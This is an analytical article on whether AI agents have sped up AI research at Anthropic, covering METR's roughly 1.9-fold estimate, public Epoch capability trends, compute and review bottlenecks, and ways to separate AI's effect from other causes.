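| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
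| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR allows for both possibilities in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

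METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors besides AI probably contributed to the initial change in late 2025.

The result is more credible because it went against expectations at METR. Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic provided its models for free.

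Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but outsiders can't test METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

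METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research and development.

These findings are strong evidence that weak judgement doesn't have to cancel out the benefits of speed. McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. Anthropic appears to have become much faster anyway. But the index measures progress on scored tasks, so it doesn't show whether the new models' judgement in open-ended research improved at the same rate.

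### The public trend

Progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up, but much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before (roughly 15 points a year, up from 8). Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's production code at the time, so coding agents can't have caused the change.

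Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated that the best public score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That was about the same rate as before, even though agents had taken over most of the coding at Anthropic during that period.

This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. The public trend follows the best released model from any company, while METR examined a single company and included its unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

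That jump could have had a different cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the larger size produced the jump, progress might return to a slower pace with later models. Anthropic might also focus more on the benchmarks it uses internally, which would raise its own scores more than Epoch AI's. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the size explanation, at least for the acceleration as a whole, and so is the continued improvement of the unreleased models.

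### Where the extra work goes

Ordinary software development shows a similar gap between activity and outcomes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, was on course for about 14 billion code changes in 2026, up from about one billion in 2025.

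Software often has test suites, so a lack of verifiers can't fully explain this gap. Someone still has to decide what to build, fit new code into a product and judge whether it is ready to release, and users have to want it. Research has equivalents of all these steps, so faster coding wouldn't speed up research in proportion even if every experiment had a perfect test.

Review also causes delays, and Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. It now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before merging. This is a useful addition to human review, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures on the company's chat website.

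Computing power may also limit progress. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents didn't necessarily cause the increase. A safety measure that month provided better evidence that computing power is scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, the computing power those models used in a set of training workloads fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed machines, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other experiments they considered worth running.

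With such a limit, individual researchers could become much more productive while the company as a whole sped up only modestly. In the earlier formula, labour and computing power have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If computing power is fixed, six times as much labour raises output 1.7-fold and twelve times as much raises it 1.8-fold. Researchers could therefore be right that their productivity had doubled within a few months, even if the company's progress hardly changed. The match with METR's estimate is partly luck, because other values in the formula would give very different results. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

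Some benefits may not have appeared yet. A new idea has to be tested in small experiments and then used in a large training run before it can affect a model's scores, and the public sees those scores only when the company releases the model. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in METR's study between July and October. Public results from the autumn may therefore reflect the agents researchers had in the spring rather than the stronger ones they used later.

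Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI capabilities have improved faster but that each further gain has required more research spending, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, AI could be contributing a lot to research even if the pace of progress is steady, because progress might have slowed without it.

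### Separating AI's effect from other changes

A company's records show how much progress it made with AI, but estimating AI's effect also requires a judgement about how much progress the company would have made without it. Suppose a laboratory made 10 units of progress last year and 20 this year, while also hiring more researchers, buying more chips and finding a better training method. If it would have made 16 units this year without AI, then AI made its progress 1.25 times as fast. If it would have made only 8, the factor is 2.5.

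Benchmark scores and reported productivity can rise together because agents speed up the work that produces a better model, or because a better model comes from an unrelated discovery and then makes the agents more useful. Staff who know that a new model is impressive may also give it more credit for their own work.

METR researchers say AI companies could release much more relevant data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the data its economists would like to see. An experiment would provide stronger evidence. A laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams using either its newest agents or agents from a year earlier, give both groups the same computing budget, and have experts grade the results without knowing which agents each team used. The projects would have to include open-ended questions, and the laboratory would have to count the time people spent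 checking and correcting the work.

Even this trial wouldn't measure how much the agents speed up the whole company. If the newer agents helped a team think of more good experiments, the team might get much further within its trial budget. But once every team had the same agents, they would all compete for the same chips, and the total gain could be smaller than the trial suggested.
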